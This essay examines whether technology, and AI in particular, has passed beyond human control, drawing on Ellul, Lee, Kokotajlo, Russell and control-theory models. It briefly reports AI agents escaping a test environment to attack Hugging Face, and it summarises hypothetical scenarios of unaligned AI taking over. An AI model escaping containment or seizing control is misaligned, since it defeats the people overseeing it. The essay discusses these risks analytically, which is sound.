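# Has Technology Already Passed Beyond Human Control? The Arguments That It Has and the Case Against Them

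## What it means to say that technology is out of control

People who say that technology is out of human control believe that technical systems develop and spread without anyone directing them, and some add that nobody could redirect them any more. The idea has a long history in social thought and is now part of the debate about artificial intelligence. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) recounts how the English writer Samuel Butler raised the prospect of people becoming servants to their machines in an 1863 essay. In the twentieth century, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner built theories of modern society around the same suspicion, and Allan Dafoe has since linked it to military and economic competition.

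In late 2026, the idea that technology is out of control appears in the news. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He also asked his industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) is inevitable. Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026) says humanity is already "outsourcing its executive control" of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to algorithms. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future, recounts how hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without approval of each step) escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. But TechRadar's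 *It might be that we would have been better off* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who thinks the world might have been better off without AI, told the Guardian, "My gut is that we're still in control."

These people are talking about different things. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is a running machine, and its operators may regain control by switching it off. Wang worries about the development of one technology, which continues in many firms and countries however well any particular machine behaves. Resilience describes the whole technical order, meaning the machines, organisations and habits that people now live inside.

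### The car at three levels

The car illustrates the difference. A single car is about as controllable as a technology gets, since it turns when the driver turns the wheel. The car industry is harder to control. No manufacturer decides how many cars the world will build, and one that cuts its output because it thinks there are too many will mostly lose customers to its rivals. In a city built around the car, houses, shops and workplaces are so far apart that daily life depends on driving. A resident may steer perfectly and still have no control over traffic jams and no practical way of doing without a car.

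*On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces a passage on information technology whose writers accept that designers can control artifacts at a small scale. At a large scale, they argue, networks of interacting programs such as algorithmic traders behave in ways that nobody can trace to a cause, and so nobody can control them. The example of a traffic jam suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Nobody can trace a jam to a guilty driver, but a city can still reduce traffic by charging people to drive into the centre. When causes can't be traced, nobody can control every part of a system, but people may still be able to influence its overall behaviour.

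### Determinism and autonomous technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Hard determinists think human choice plays no real part in this. Soft determinists, according to Aberystwyth University's summary, allow more room for human control and for differences between cultures. The line between the two is blurry in practice. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, classes as hard the idea that technology fixes the range of options, such as nuclear or solar power, and society picks among them. That idea gives human choice a role, so by the definition above it belongs with the soft version.

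The definition also combines two claims, one about invention and one about social effects. Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist is about social effects, and doesn't explain why anybody built a steam-mill. A determinist about invention only might think that the motor car was bound to come once engines were light enough, but that cities could have kept it at their edges. A determinist about social effects only might think that the car could easily have lost out to the electric tram, but that sprawling suburbs had to follow once it won.

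The two kinds of determinism leave room for control at different stages. If invention is inevitable, people can hope to govern a technology only after it exists, by deciding who uses it and how. If adopting a technology determines its social effects, they have to act before it is adopted. Only someone who holds the strict form of both beliefs would conclude that people had no control at any stage.

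Autonomous technology is a separate idea. The term refers to technology whose overall development no person, group or institution directs. It doesn't mean machines that run unattended, such as self-driving cars, and even a world full of hand-driven cars might qualify. UMSL credits Winner with the view that people may control individual developments but not innovation as a whole. One can accept this without being a determinist, since a process can lack both a director and a fixed route, as a crowd leaving a stadium does. Even if nobody directs technology, somebody might be able to, and much of the argument about technology concerns this distinction.

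### What control requires

A lot of writing about loss of control never defines control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* by defining it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reach them reliably, where the goals are "not a foregone conclusion". Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which no winner could win again at will.

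The definition contains no mention of control *over* anything. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will stay hungry, as Chin and colleagues point out, so what counts is whether people get what they set out to get. They call whoever sets the goals the entity, which may be a person, a company or something as loose as a research community, and they call whatever the entity uses to reach its goals the system. Control then has four requirements:

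- The entity can set goals, and can reset them when they fail or stop being worth having.
- The system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which keeps running as conditions change.
- The system has enough capacity to meet disturbances. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety, and a heater that copes with frost but not with a blizzard lacks it.
- The goals of the subsystems are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

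In symbols, let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably reach it. An entity has control of *g* if it has an available system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". It may have control of *g* but not of another goal *h*, even if *h* is a sub-goal of *g*. The claim that technology is out of control is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the entity and the goal.

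On most days, a driver on the way to the airport meets all four requirements. She can reset her goals at several levels, since if the road is jammed she can take another route, book a later flight, or give up the trip and stay safe. Her loop consists of seeing the road, choosing what to do and working the pedals, and it breaks if the sun blinds her, if she is drunk, or if she brakes a moment too late. Her capacity depends on whether the tyres and brakes can cope with ice. The brakes and transmission also have to serve her purpose, though she designed neither.

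A carmaker usually meets these conditions too, as long as its goal is to sell cars at a profit. It can drop a model that nobody buys, track its sales, build enough factory space to meet a jump in demand and pay its dealers in a way that aligns their goals with its own. If the same firm's goal were a world with fewer cars, it would fail the capacity condition, because it can't stop its rivals from building cars.

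Suppose a town council wants half of all trips to be on foot or by bus. It can adopt the goal, but an electorate of drivers may vote it out at the next election. Its sensing may be poor. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that plans its routes from the data of people who use its app, and so cuts services that elderly passengers rely on. The council has the capacity to paint bus lanes but not to move houses closer to the shops. Alignment can fail too, because households that buy a second car have sensible reasons for doing so but work against the plan. The town could fail on all four counts even if every driver in it passed on all of them.

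On capacity, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and they count only the second towards control. A heater with capped output, for example, has power it will never use. Similarly, a council that wants fewer cars and has the legal power to close the centre to them, but never will, has lost control of its goal by this definition. That seems right as a forecast, but the definition doesn't separate "can't" from "won't". Anyone who claims that technology has gone beyond human control needs to keep the two apart, because people who won't do something may change their minds.

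Believing that technology can't be controlled can itself leave it uncontrolled. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". An official who is sure that nobody can steer technology won't try to, and it is then hard to tell from outside whether anyone could have.

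### Losing control by degrees

On this account, an entity can lose control at one level and keep it at another. If a delivery company's truck skids off the road and the company sends a replacement, the driver has lost control of the truck, but the company still controls its deliveries. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers at once, the company loses control too. The company can also lose control of its deliveries while a driver keeps full control of his truck, as when he steals it and its cargo.

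Chin and colleagues use the Titanic to show how failure at one level can cause failure at the level above. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments and probably sailed on to New York, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, the losses were unequal. The captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and reached America late.

They conclude that loss of control is common and long predates advanced AI. People miss trains, governments lose elections, and societies suffer epidemics. AI far below superintelligence can also make people lose control by disrupting a system they depend on, even if no AI gains control in their place.

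This finding nearly follows from the definition alone. If a missed train counts as a loss of control, people have been losing control for as long as there have been trains, and the finding does little to show whether anything worse is happening. Chin and colleagues seem aware of this, because they mostly emphasize recovery. They distinguish failures that die down from failures that grow, and they accept that some losses might be irreversible for humanity as a whole if people lost the capacity to choose goals as well as to reach them.

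### Lee's objection: nobody ever had control

Edward A. Lee's *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) bluntly answers its own question: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee, an engineer who has worked with software for about forty years, begins by asking who "we" are. He finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd, but the question changes if "we" means Silicon Valley engineers, investors, or politicians. He also asks what sort of control people mean. He suggests that steering technology is like steering a car while the map keeps changing, because each turn alters the ground ahead.

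Lee's main argument is that what a programmer produces depends more on existing tools, libraries and languages than on deliberate decisions, and that whether it survives depends largely on the culture that receives it. He used to think of his programs as his own creations, a view he now calls "digital creationism". He borrows a comparison from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back, and a bad boat sinks before anyone copies it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. On this view, engineers supply mutations. Users change too, as Facebook's users did, and then they change the product in turn. Lee thinks this is why privacy laws aimed at companies have achieved little besides pop-ups and small print.

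Even if he is right about all of that, his argument doesn't apply to the driver, a hospital or a company with a fleet of trucks, because each of them had control of particular goals and can lose it. His argument applies to the development of whole technologies and to the technical order, and even there he moves rather quickly from how things arose to what people can do about them. Dog breeders didn't design the dog either, but they have had a large influence on what it became.

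The claim about humanity also looks too strong. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as an example of control at that scale. People detected that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and saw it begin to recover. One success with a narrow group of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could do the same with computing, but it makes "absurd" the wrong word. The same paper describes humanity as "in the driver's seat" for most of history, which is hard to reconcile with its admission that humanity has no central authority and no control loop that anyone designed, so Lee has the stronger argument on that point.

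Lee's own remedy is less convincing. He says that people can nudge technology even though they don't control it, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. But a pilot who nudges a supertanker into the port of his choice controls it by any ordinary standard. Chin and colleagues mention Lee only in passing, but they answer two other writers, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that control consists largely of watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, as the delivery company does when it sets routes and pays bonuses without holding the steering wheel. Lee could use his changing map to argue that nobody knows where a nudge will end up. That would be a point about reliability, which comes in degrees, and the privacy laws are one piece of evidence for it.

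If nobody ever directed technology as a whole, "return" can't mean regaining a lost mastery. It might mean going back to an earlier technical condition, but that may have become impossible long ago. *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) reads Lee as saying that people and machines now live in obligate symbiosis, like cows and the bacteria that digest their grass, so that a sudden disappearance of machines would plunge humanity back into the Dark Ages. Even so, a gradual reduction might be possible where a sudden loss would be disastrous. A city that couldn't feed itself for a week without vehicles, for example, might still give up most of its cars over forty years.

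Lee's argument doesn't rule out particular people regaining a particular power they once had, such as a town's power to plan its streets or a doctor's power to overrule a machine. Lee also credited people in 2021 with the ability to nudge technology. They would lose that ability if laws, boycotts and incentives no longer made any difference to technology's direction, whether or not anyone called it control.

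## How to tell whether a point of no return has been passed

People could lose that ability well before any disaster made the loss obvious. A supertanker needs miles to turn, so one heading for rocks may be beyond saving while it is still in open water and everything on board works. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That might come years before the milestones forecasters usually watch, such as the world economy doubling in four years. He was thinking about career plans. Someone whose training takes ten years needs to know whether they will still be able to influence the outcome when they finish, and they can't work that out from the date on which AI takes over.

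In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has built an AI more capable than people and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make its aims match human ones. Rivals will soon have their own version, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They release theirs, and the only possible defence is another unaligned AI. The AI conquest may take years, but it's already too late to prevent it.

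In another example, which involves no superhuman AI, limited systems spread through the economy and improve faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that slowing them down becomes politically hopeless. In the remaining example, AI is good at little except persuasion, but rich factions have used it to make public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people who worry about AI might break up or get worse at seeking the truth.

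In the economic and persuasion cases, nothing physical prevents people from switching the systems off if enough of them want to. These cases would therefore be points of no return only if people could never regain the will to do it.

Whether a point of no return has been passed also depends on who "we" refers to. AI risk reducers were a small group in 2020, and they could lose their influence without humanity losing its own. For example, governments could stop listening to them and later adopt similar policies for other reasons.

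The idea applies outside AI too. Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, on climate change. Its effects arrive so late that people could pass the point of no return long before they felt the worst of it, so Ord concludes that they should focus on "the time when you can do something about it". Kokotajlo later added a note to his post distinguishing points of no return caused by AI from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause, either of which can make a career plan fail.

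### Why there may be no single date

A reader on LessWrong, the forum that published the post, objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. The reader gives the example of a dropped ball that a net has to catch before it hits the ground. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can stop it at up to 19.6 metres per second works for the first two seconds of the fall, and a net that can stop it at twice that speed works for four. Because the point of no return depends on the strength of the intervention, nobody can find its date first and then use it to decide how strong the intervention must be.

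The reader also thought that a pessimist about AI should believe most of the loss has already happened, but not at any single moment. Humanity lost a little when OpenAI launched, and a little when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment. It lost a little when Samuel Butler and Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, turned out to be two different people, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. The list is partly a joke, but each event may have lowered the chance of a good outcome, and none of them was the moment when everything went wrong. There might be no date on which humanity lost the chance to prevent an AI takeover, even though the takeover itself would have one.

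Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a "we", and that he measures the loss against the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point comes when most of what little they have left is gone.

This answers the pessimist by definition. Oddly, the definition would let a group whose influence halves every ten years say in 2020, 2030 and 2040 that the point of no return still lay ahead, although by 2040 it would have a quarter of the influence it had in 2020. It seems better to use a fixed test of whether the people in question can still bring about the outcome they want.

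The date of a point of no return depends on which interventions are available, but influence doesn't always decline smoothly up to that date. An identifiable point of no return would be surprising and need an explanation. In some cases there is one, because the problem compounds until the available remedies can no longer fix it. Influence can also grow as people learn what to do. People in 1960 had more time to prepare for advanced AI than anyone has now, but very little idea how to use that time.

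### Two clocks

Kokotajlo describes one point of no return, while Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes two transitions. Gardels reported Russell's remarks from a podcast in July 2026 in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. The later transition comes when AI systems are so capable that they will achieve their objectives whatever those are, and people "no longer have a say in what happens". The earlier one comes when too little time remains before that to solve the control problem, that is, how to keep such systems aligned with what people want. Russell says the earlier transition is much harder to perceive, and that "most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point."

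The headline of the article goes further than this. Gardels presents Russell as believing that AI has crossed the long-feared threshold, but in the quoted remarks Russell talks about what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens", which suggests he thinks it is still in the future. He also says that neither transition is sharp. The claim most of his contacts accept is about the earlier transition.

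It is weak evidence even for that. Russell doesn't say how many people he asked, who they were or how he put the question, and people who discuss AI with a well-known critic of the industry may be more worried than their colleagues. The judgement he reports also depends on forecasts of how fast AI will improve and how long an unsolved research problem will take, and experts can agree about both and be wrong. He also reports that people inside AI companies admit they don't know how to solve the control problem. That is a little more useful, because they have a reason to say the opposite, but it supports only the view that a solution is some way off.

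Russell's comparison is easier to examine as two lengths of time. Let *L* be the number of years left before people lose their say, if AI keeps developing at its present pace. Let *S* be the number of years needed to solve the control problem and get the solution into use. *S* includes the time needed for adoption because a method that one company has and its rivals ignore wouldn't help in Kokotajlo's first example. The earlier transition happens when *L* falls below *S*.

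Suppose *L* is 6 years and *S* is 10. At the present pace, the solution arrives four years too late. But *L* depends on the pace, and if developers halve the pace, *L* becomes 12 years and the solution arrives with two years to spare. So "we have passed the point" can mean "we have passed it unless we slow down", which is close to a call for action. Russell says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want to stop if everyone else does.

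In this example, any pace up to 60 per cent of the present one leaves enough time, because 6 divided by 0.6 is 10, so developers don't need to halve the pace. If they wait, they will have to slow down more. The table assumes that work on the control problem continues throughout, so each year of waiting takes a year off both the time left and the time that work still needs.

| Years of waiting at full pace | *L* | *S* | Fastest pace that still leaves enough time |
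|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 60% of the present pace |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | none |

The gap between the clocks is four years in every row, but the remedy gets harder with waiting. If the most that any realistic agreement could achieve is to halve the pace, the real point of no return comes after two years of waiting, which is after Russell's earlier transition and four years before his later one. If a complete halt were realistic, the point of no return would come only at the end of the sixth year. Two people could therefore agree on both clocks and still disagree about whether it is too late, because they disagree about how much of a slowdown is politically realistic.

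Slowing down might also lengthen *S*, because some safety research may need advanced AI systems to study. If *S* rises from 10 years to 14 when the pace is halved, 12 years aren't enough. In the extreme case, where safety research slows down as much as everything else, *S* becomes 20 and slowing down achieves nothing. So whether a slowdown helps depends on how much safety research people can do without more powerful AI.

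They can also shorten *S* directly. According to Russell, people in AI companies say they are "not really even working on" the control problem, because they have to get the next version out before their competitors do. If that is partly true, the length of *S* depends on how companies spend their money as well as on how hard the problem is. Doubling the number of researchers wouldn't halve *S*, but in the example it only has to fall from 10 years to just under 6.

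Nobody knows either number, and comparing best guesses can mislead. Suppose *L* is equally likely to be 3 years or 15, and *S* is equally likely to be 5 or 10, independently of *L*. The average of *L* is 9 and the average of *S* is 7.5, so on average there is enough time. But there is a 50% chance that *L* is 3, in which case there isn't enough time, whichever value *S* takes. The answer to "have we passed it?" should therefore be a probability, given with an assumption about the pace.

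### When a problem outgrows the remedy

The two clocks show a race against a deadline, but other points of no return have no deadline and arise because the problem grows faster as it gets bigger.

In a hypothetical lake, a weed covers *x* hectares and grows at a yearly rate *g* of 0.5, or 50 per cent. A crew can clear at most *u* = 10 hectares a year. If the crew clears as much as it can, the weed's area changes by *gx* − *u* hectares a year. At 20 hectares, growth and clearing are both 10 hectares a year, so the area stays the same. In general, this threshold is *u*/*g*. The crew can clear the weed if it works hard enough while the area is below the threshold, but once the area is above it, the weed keeps spreading whatever the crew does.

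Small differences near the threshold have large effects. If the crew starts when the weed covers 16 hectares, the area falls to 14 after one year, then to 11 and 6.5, and in the fourth year the weed is gone. If the crew starts at 24 hectares, the area grows despite the same effort, to 26 after one year, then to 29, 33.5 and about 40.

Nothing special happens on the day the weed covers 20 hectares. Suppose it covers 12 hectares now, nobody clears any of it, and the fishing collapses at 100. The weed reaches 18 hectares after one year and 27 after two. During the second year, the villagers lose their chance to stop it, but the fishing doesn't collapse until the sixth. If they start clearing at 27 hectares, they can delay the collapse until the ninth year but can't prevent it. For a long time, their efforts might look like a partial success.

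But the villagers can move the threshold. If they hire more people and clear 15 hectares a year, it rises from 20 to 30, and the 24 hectares that were beyond saving become recoverable. If they keep the same crew but cut the growth rate to 0.25, perhaps by keeping fertiliser out of the water, it rises to 40. Doing both raises it to 60. Someone who says the problem is past the point of no return may be assuming that the crew and the fertiliser will stay as they are.

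Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has a general concept for this called the viability kernel. Let *K* be the set of acceptable conditions. The viability kernel is the set of starting points from which at least one available course of action keeps the system inside *K* for ever. If *K* means that the weed covers at most 50 hectares, so that boats can still reach the harbour, then the kernel runs from 0 to 20 hectares. At 35 hectares the boats still come and go, but the lake has left the kernel, and the harbour will close within two years even if the crew does its best.

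The kernel makes the LessWrong reader's objection precise. Its boundary depends on which actions are available and which conditions count as acceptable, so people who disagree about either will draw it in different places. Being inside the kernel requires only that a good course of action exists, so people might be inside it and still fail because they can't work out what to do.

Kokotajlo's economic example roughly fits the lake model. The more AI is in use, the more money it makes and the more of it people build, while the political capacity to restrain it stays limited. In his persuasion example, the threshold *u* itself falls as people lose the ability to reason together, so they can cross it even if the original problem has stopped growing.

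But *u* could also rise with the problem, because alarm attracts money and votes. Russell recalls an AI company's chief executive who expects governments to act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster and considers that the best case. If the executive is right, much depends on whether such a disaster happens before or after the threshold.

The assumption of steady growth matters even more. In a real lake, growth slows as the weed runs out of room. Suppose the weed adds *gx*(1 − *x*/*M*) hectares a year, where *M* is the size of the lake. Growth is then fastest when the weed covers half the water. In a lake of 60 hectares, it never exceeds 7.5 hectares a year, so a crew that can clear 10 hectares a year will always get rid of the weed eventually, and there is no point of no return. In a lake of 100 hectares, growth peaks at 12.5 hectares a year, and the crew can't get rid of the weed if it starts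 after the weed has covered about 28 hectares. Anyone who claims that a technology has passed the point of no return therefore has to show that its growth is fast now and will continue for long enough.

### Three strengths of "no return"

The threshold also depends on who is clearing the weed. Suppose three villages share the lake, and each can clear 5 hectares a year. If the weed grows by 50 per cent a year, one village can control at most 10 hectares, two can control 20, and all three can control 30. If the weed covers 16 hectares, a villager can truthfully say "we can't stop this" about her own village, even though two villages together could stop it.

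"No return" can therefore mean three things of increasing strength:

- **No actor alone can reverse it.** One village, company or country can't change the outcome, whatever it does.
- **No feasible coalition can reverse it.** No group that could realistically form would have enough power, even if a larger group would.
- **Nothing can reverse it.** No group of any size could do so by any means, as when a species of fish has died out and nobody has kept a living trace of it.

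With 24 hectares of weed, all three villages have to cooperate. If one of them will never join, no feasible coalition can save the lake, even though the people around it are physically able to. At 40 hectares, all the villages together would fail with their present crews, but they might still find a poison or drain the lake. Those remedies might be worse than the weed, so some things that people call irreversible can be reversed, but only by means nobody wants to use.

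Most of the argument will be about which coalitions are feasible. Feasibility depends on both power and willingness, and willingness can change. A coalition may still be feasible even if nobody has built it yet, or if it failed last year when people were less frightened. Showing that it is infeasible requires explaining why the missing partners won't join later. They might, for example, depend too heavily on the technology to survive without it, or there might not be enough time left to persuade them. Kokotajlo gives such reasons in all three of his examples, so his point of no return is usually about feasible coalitions. In his first example, it becomes a claim that nothing can help once the unaligned AI has won.

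These claims also need different evidence. To show that no actor can reverse a development alone, it may be enough to show what happens to a company that tries. It is much harder to establish that no coalition can reverse it, because that claim covers agreements nobody has attempted, and because rivals have agreed to give things up before. Even a long record of failure wouldn't show that nothing can reverse it. That would require a reason why every future attempt must also fail, such as a physical limit or an opponent that people could never overpower.

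## Ellul's self-growing technique and Winner's revision

Jacques Ellul, a historian and sociologist at the University of Bordeaux, argued that attempts to control technology fail because they create more of it. People try to control technical systems with better methods, such as safety devices, expert committees and planning departments, but these methods are technical too. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) made this argument part of a theory of modern life that covers schools, sport and government as well as machines.

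Ellul calls his subject technique, by which he means all the methods that people choose for their efficiency. An assembly line is a technique, and so are a filing system, a standardised school test and an athlete's training plan. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote the foreword to the English edition, stresses that in Ellul's theory technique takes over without a plot or plan, and "no one wills it".

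Ellul thought that custom and religion kept the techniques of older societies within limits, but that this changed in the nineteenth century. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* sets out the reasons. Europe had accumulated centuries of scientific knowledge, its population was growing, and its economy was both stable and adaptable. People also wanted to exploit technical possibilities wherever they found them. Perhaps most importantly, they were willing to give up old taboos and loosen their ties to family and village. Factories then drew workers into the cities and loosened those ties further.

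### From fingerprints to surveillance in five steps

Ellul wrote about policing, and an imaginary city's police force can illustrate his argument. Its detectives identify burglars from memory until someone shows that a fingerprint file would identify three times as many. According to Ellul, the city doesn't really choose the file, any more than a person chooses whether four is more than three, and he calls this automatism. A police chief could refuse to buy the file, but he would have to explain every burglar who got away, and his successor would probably buy it anyway.

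Soon the file holds half a million cards and nobody can find anything in it. The police need a classification system, then clerks who understand it, then a computer. Burglars start wearing gloves, so the police turn to cameras and DNA. This is self-augmentation, in which techniques create problems and openings that call for more techniques, and the number of technicians grows too. The process doesn't need geniuses, because thousands of ordinary technicians each add a small improvement. Ellul's two laws of the process are that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it grows geometrically, with each gain making the next one larger.

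By now the police rely on the vehicle register, phone records and bank records, and the courts have reorganised to handle the new evidence. *Technique and Control*, a recent book on Ellul, describes his view that nobody can change one technique without having to change many others. He also thought people can't keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. The police don't know in advance who will commit a burglary, so a system that is good at catching burglars has to keep records on everyone.

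Other cities copy the system. Schools use similar methods to find truants, and welfare offices use them to find false claims. Ellul expected this to happen under any kind of government, and he thought technique played much the same role in the Soviet Union as in the United States.

Eventually someone asks whether the city should be watching its residents so closely. The council orders a study of how many crimes the cameras solve and how often they pick out the wrong person. The figures are good, so the council keeps the cameras. But it has judged them only by the standard their makers designed them to meet, and residents who simply dislike being watched have no figure to set against it. In Ellul's words, technique "tolerates no judgment from without". By this stage, voters judge the council by the police statistics.

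The last chapter of the English edition, *The Technological Society* (1964), explains why Ellul expects remedies to fail. He says of technical society that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". Some technicians want to build new instruments to help people cope with the old ones, as when a police force with too much footage buys software to search it. Others want to give technical society a new purpose. But Ellul argues that technicians can only work towards a purpose they can measure, so they would reduce human needs to numbers and ignore whatever they couldn't measure. He is equally critical of the humanists, whose appeals to the soul he thinks have no effect on engineers.

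This argument has a gap, because a remedy can be technical and still reduce what people were worried about. A law that makes the police delete footage after one day requires clerks, software and inspectors, but it leaves the police knowing less about everyone. Ellul counts the clerks and the software as more technique, but he doesn't take the deleted footage into account.

### The dispute at Santa Barbara

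In March 1962, two years before the book appeared in English, the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored a week-long conference on technology in Santa Barbara, California, for about two dozen experts. Ellul didn't attend but sent a long essay summarising his main arguments. The editor of the conference papers hoped to put technology under "the control of reason", but Ellul argued that technique had already outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies.

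The New Atlantis describes three of the reactions. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, who edited *Scientific American*, had few objections except that the idea of technique was too broad. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, joked that Ellul was a pessimist because he had grown up on printed paper, while optimists like himself had grown up on wood shavings and brass filings.

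Watson-Watt's joke is a weak argument, since someone who can build a radar set may still be wrong about what technology does to a society. Radar fits Ellul's theory fairly well, because each side in the Second World War found ways to disrupt the other's radar and then had to improve its own. Piel's mild complaint did more to weaken Ellul's case, because if technique includes every orderly method, it is easy to find everywhere. This became one of the main objections to the book.

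### Heidegger's different claim

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger published "The Question Concerning Technology" in the same year as Ellul's book, and critics have called both men too general, too gloomy and too deterministic. But unlike Ellul, Heidegger thinks that modern technology is first a way of seeing and only then a collection of machines, and that people who see this way treat everything as a resource available for use.

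Heidegger's example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the two banks and left the river much as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Even as scenery, the river is now a resource for the holiday industry. People become resources too, and he points to the phrase "human resources" as a sign of this.

Nobody decided to see the world this way, and Heidegger thinks people can't end it by an act of will. A government that wanted people to stop seeing rivers as resources would set targets, run campaigns and measure public attitudes, and so would treat those attitudes as something else to manage. He thinks people can at least notice what is happening and be ready for another way of seeing, which art might help prepare.

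Ellul rejected any connection with Heidegger, whose politics he had known about since 1934 and whose abstract language he disliked. Their claims also have different consequences for control. Ellul's claim is about what institutions do, so a city that gave up a useful technique would be evidence against it. It wouldn't be evidence against Heidegger's claim, because people could close every power station on the Rhine and still see the river as a resource, perhaps for kayaking. They could also have all the control that Chin and colleagues ask for and still see everything around them only as resources. So even if Heidegger is right, people may still be able to stop any particular technology.

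### Can events prove Ellul wrong?

An early reviewer, a sociology professor, complained that nobody could falsify Ellul's thesis because it was largely true by definition. The complaint is mostly fair. If the imaginary city buys cameras, that is technique, but so is banning them, because the city would have to pass a law and appoint inspectors, which is administrative technique. Since the theory fits both outcomes, it doesn't help predict which will happen. Ellul also treats jazz, progressive schools and professional sport as technique, because he sees them as ways of fitting people into technical society.

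Ellul accepted that he might be wrong. In his foreword he calls the book an extrapolation that "may be proved false by events", and says things will go as he describes if people don't pull themselves together. But this condition protects his prediction from most contrary evidence. If people restrain a technology, he can say they have pulled themselves together and his prediction never covered that case. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the last chapter, where he calls it vanity to think that anyone can guide technique at all.

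Some of his narrower claims are easier to test. His law that technical progress is irreversible would be false if people gave up techniques that still worked, and they have done so several times since 1954. He also says that armies and industries adopted automation because it had become possible, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards. In the early history of the computer, according to *Technique and Control*, the reasons came first. The Allies needed faster ballistic calculations for their artillery during the Second World War, which led to one of the first electronic computers. The US Department of Defense later paid for the network that grew into the internet. The book concludes that Ellul plays down the role of governments and businesses in innovation, although he doesn't deny it altogether.

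### Efficient at what?

The argument also depends heavily on its first step, that people automatically adopt the most efficient method. Efficiency is the ratio of what people get to what they put in, so nobody can calculate it until someone has decided what to count. Suppose the city has a fixed sum to spend on preventing burglary and can buy one of three things.

| Method | Burglaries prevented | Burglars convicted | Innocent people questioned |
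|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| More detectives | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Better locks and street lights | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Cameras are the most efficient way to convict burglars, and locks are the most efficient way to prevent burglary. Detectives don't come first in any column, but they can be the best choice for a council that wants convictions and also wants to avoid questioning innocent people. If the council thinks questioning four innocent people is as bad as losing one conviction, cameras score 150 − 100 = 50 and detectives score 90 − 12.5 = 77.5. If it thinks questioning ten innocent people is as bad as losing one conviction, cameras score higher, at 110 to 85. The best choice changes because the council's values change, while the technology stays the same.

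The fingerprint file was a much easier choice, because it caught more burglars than memory did, probably made fewer mistakes and didn't cost much. Ellul's comparison with four and three works well when one method is better on every measure that anyone cares about, but not when the measures conflict, which is usually when people argue about technology.

Ellul could answer that the person who chooses what to count will be a technician, who will choose whatever is easy to count. That is often true, but it's a claim about who has power in an organisation, which can differ between organisations. *Technique and Control* uses social media algorithms as an example of technique that develops independently of human will, but then mentions that they are programmed to maximise clicks or time spent on the platform. Somebody at the company set that goal, and advertising revenue is an obvious motive.

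The philosopher Andrew Feenberg turns this into a general reply in *Questioning Technology* (1999). He argues that technical requirements usually leave several workable designs open, and that social interests decide between them. He draws partly on a well-known study of the early bicycle, but his best example is child labour. When Parliament debated restricting it in the nineteenth century, opponents warned that limits would ruin British industry. Parliament passed the limits, industry adapted and kept growing, and nobody now considers a factory inefficient because it employs no children.

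Feenberg also describes the boilers on American steamboats, which kept exploding for decades after engineers knew how to make them safer. Congress imposed strict standards in 1852. After that, safety was part of what engineers meant by a good boiler. A standard can therefore look purely technical once people forget the political decision behind it.

Efficiency didn't settle the outcome in either example, but in both a legislature had to bind a whole industry. A single mill owner who sent the children home might have lost business to his competitors. Feenberg's examples are therefore a good answer to the claim that technique allows only one design, but they don't show that the people who have to choose are free to pick another.

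### The best defence of Ellul

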